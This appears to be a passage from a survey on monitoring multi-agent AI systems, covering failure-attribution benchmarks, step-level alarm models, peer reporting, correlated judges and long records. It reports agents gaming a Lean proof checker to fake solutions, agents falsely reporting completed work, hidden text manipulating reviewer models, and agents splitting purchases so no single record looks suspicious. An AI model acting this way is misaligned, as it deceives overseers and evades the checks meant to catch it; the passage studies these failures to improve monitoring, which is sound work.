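| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, short runs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | Who&When, long runs | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

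The newest models are much better than those of 2025, but they still name the wrong step in about half of the short runs (9 steps on average) and most of the long ones (29 steps on average). The exact figures are uncertain. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which each run would change the score by 3.6 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, as *FALAT* (2026) did a few months earlier. I think this understates the progress. All five frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested found the right step more often than any of their seven small ones. The best directly prompted model in *FALAT*, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 18.9 per cent of long runs, and Opus 4.8 has roughly doubled that rate.

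A judge's answer may also leave out information contained in the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short runs, against 14.3 per cent for the best prompt. However, the classifiers learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark, so their accuracy may partly come from patterns specific to that benchmark.

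DeFA scored 80.3 per cent on Who&When Pro, but that benchmark is easier than the original Who&When. Given the whole run and a single question, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 17.9 per cent of the original runs and 69.7 per cent of the Pro runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), Pro's 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. This method gives firm evidence of what caused the failure, but an inserted error may stand out from the text around it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Pro that can help a judge even if it doesn't understand the failure.

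These tests also start from failed runs, so, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, Pro sets no limit on false alarms. A live monitor reads mostly sound runs, and a judge that always blames someone would be useless for that task.

### Judging an unfinished run

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that checks a run after each step. It either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent at fault. In purchasing, it would have to raise the alarm after the approver writes that €1,200 is below the €1,000 limit and before the payer acts on this.

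Training had two stages. The model first learned from pairs of unfinished runs that were identical except that one ended with the decisive error. The right answer was "alarm" for the run with the error and "continue" for the other. In the second stage, the model earned more reward the closer its alarm came to the right step, and additional reward if it named the right agent.

On new runs from the same collection, called AFTraj-2K, the trained model identified the exact step of the error in 59.5 per cent of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general model in the comparison, identified the step in 54.0 per cent but raised false alarms in 43.2 per cent. At 200 purchases a day, these rates would mean about 5 false alarms a day from the trained model and 86 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training thus helped far more with avoiding false alarms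 than with finding errors. The comparison did not include the frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

The 2.4 per cent is probably too low for ordinary use. A successful run counted as sound only if it contained no invalid tool call and a language model found every step consistent with its stated goal. This filter removed runs with the small slips that real successful runs contain. For failures that arose naturally, language models voted on where the decisive error was, so the test partly measures agreement with other judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that judges' rankings on this collection depend on the mix of natural and inserted failures. The model's F1 score for exact steps was 78.9 on coding but 48.7 on open-ended tasks, which are more like purchasing.

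AgentForesight's lead on Who&When is harder to interpret. It scored 57.7 per cent for the exact step, against 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With at most 184 runs, these percentages cannot come from the same number of runs. The smallest counts that fit are 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 43. One explanation is that the score leaves out runs in which a model raised no alarm. If so, AgentForesight may have located no more errors than DeepSeek but raised fewer misplaced alarms.

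### Agents that report each other

Agents in a group read each other's work, so some of them may notice a problem that no monitor was looking for. This happened in a Google DeepMind study described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026). The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a proof. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library that published every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. The first accepted proof of a conjecture closed it to the other agents.

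The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the group had properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a weakness in the software that checked submissions. This let the agent change a problem's meaning without changing its wording, so that a trivial proof passed. Other agents learned the method from the library and from messages, and by 12:43 they had used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems. The Next Web and Kumari both report that the method spread in 27 minutes.

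*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one people meant. A monitor that checked only the sequence of events would have found nothing wrong, since every submission went to the checker and passed. The group's success rate was only a weak clue, rising from about one problem closed every 92 seconds before the discovery to one every 48 seconds after it.

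Nine of the 100 agents exploited the weakness readily, and five more joined them after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. One objector, prover-beta, inspected the library after losing a difficult problem, recognised the trick and warned three others: "we have been swindled!" Another objector confirmed the weakness in a private test, posted a public warning and filed a bug report.

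Several agents also proposed fixes, including a separate check that the statement proved was the one intended. They arrived at this check by judging meaning, but an ordinary monitor could enforce much of it as a formal rule. The agents could not remove a proof or reopen a problem themselves, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

The study shows that agents can recognise and report a fraud without being told to, but it does not establish how reliable such reports are. Neither press account gives the number of false accusations or the time of the first complaint. Only 27 minutes were available, so the timing of that complaint would determine whether a person could have intervened. The fraud was also unusually easy to inspect because the library published it, and honest agents had a reason to look, since they were losing problems to it. The Next Web reports that the behaviour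 recurred in independent runs, but all the agents in the main run used one model and did one kind of task.

The Next Web also argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. It is right about the audit, but without the library and messages, the other agents would have had to discover the weakness themselves, so there would probably have been less cheating. A comparison run without these channels could show how much less.

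The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to count on a quarter of agents speaking up. In late August, Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop it. He suggests that most of the agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a representative sample of the group.

Agents' reports on their own work deserve less trust. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which ten models ran in the same software, and three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

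A company that wants to use peer reports needs someone to receive and check them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that such a system must also protect against false reports and attempts to manipulate it. Otherwise, a requester whose orders are repeatedly declined could keep accusing the approver of carelessness until someone replaced it.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may accept a bad argument for the same reason that the agents did, especially if it runs on the same model. Adding judges helps only as far as they make different mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes are worth about

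$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. As *n* grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so even an enormous panel with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 judges.

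The usual suggestion is to choose a judge from another model family, which Anderson recommends but says is still rarely done. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families to 1.5, which is a modest but useful gain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove shared errors, and its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

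None of these panels judged runs of agents; they labelled short texts or product data, or chose between pairs of answers. The figures also describe errors that judges share with each other, but a company needs to know which errors its judge shares with its agents. The DeepMind study offers a little evidence on this. In it, 24 agents recognised a fraud by others running on the same model, so a shared model doesn't hide every deviation, at least when the reader has a different stake in the outcome.

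Using a judge from a different model family would not solve two further problems. An agent could address instructions to the judge in its justification, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that hidden text in a submission can manipulate a model that reviews it. Anderson also warns that if developers reward agents for behaviour that a judge should have caught, the agents learn to hide that behaviour better or even collude against the judge.

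### Work divided among several agents

A judge that reads one agent's record may find nothing wrong because the agent did only a harmless part of the work. Suppose one agent instructs three purchasing agents to each order a different component of the same machine for €800. Each order has a sensible justification, so even a better model would approve it if it read one order at a time.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this case formally. If one company controls all the agents, the paper's remedy is to merge their records in chronological order and have the judge read the result. The coordinating agent's record is the natural place to look first, because it contains every instruction that agent sent. Starting there works for the fourth purchasing agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board, so there was no single coordinator's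 record to read.

Merging the records makes the evidence available, but a judge may still miss it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) gives some practical support for comparing runs. In 220 runs on simulated companies, the scope of a monitor determined which type of failure it found. Monitors that compared runs reported problems in 41 per cent of the runs, such as incomplete data extraction or unusual timing. The monitors produced 10,453 findings in total, and fixed rules selected about 2 per cent for people to read, or roughly one per run. That number is manageable, but the test does not show how such monitors would handle agents that divide work to hide it.

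When the agents belong to several organisations, there may be nobody who can merge their records. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory sharing of incident reports. This would help organisations recognise a failure that has already been noticed elsewhere, but a divided purchase that no company finds suspicious produces no report to share.

### Records too long to read

A merged record quickly becomes longer than a judge can read reliably. The drop from 52 to 39 per cent between short and long Who&When runs suggests that judges do worse on longer records, although the long runs also came from a different system. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents that read the transcripts missed falsified commands in them.

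DeFA divides long runs into segments. The judge reads one segment at a time in full, together with summaries of all the others, so it can trace an error from the segment where it arose to the one where it did damage. Accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed the segmentation.

*EvoGroup* (2026) extends the idea to many runs. A language model first locates a suspicious stage in each run, opening more of the record only where it needs to. It then writes a short explanation of each one, groups the explanations by type of task and looks for problems that recur within or across groups. The method is meant to improve the agents between runs, so it would need adapting for live alarms. The grouping also matters, because a monitor that sorted purchases by type of product might put the motor, the frame and the control unit in three different groups, whereas sorting by supplier or delivery address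 could bring them together.

A summary is another observation function, and it can erase the distinction the judge needs. For example, "Three routine orders, all approved" could describe either the split order or the honest purchases. DeFA reduces this risk by giving its final judge the full text of every suspicious step along with the summaries, shortening only oversized steps. But DeFA includes a step's text only if it marked the step as suspicious or traced an error through it in an earlier reading, and each of the three €800 orders looks routine until it is connected with the other two.
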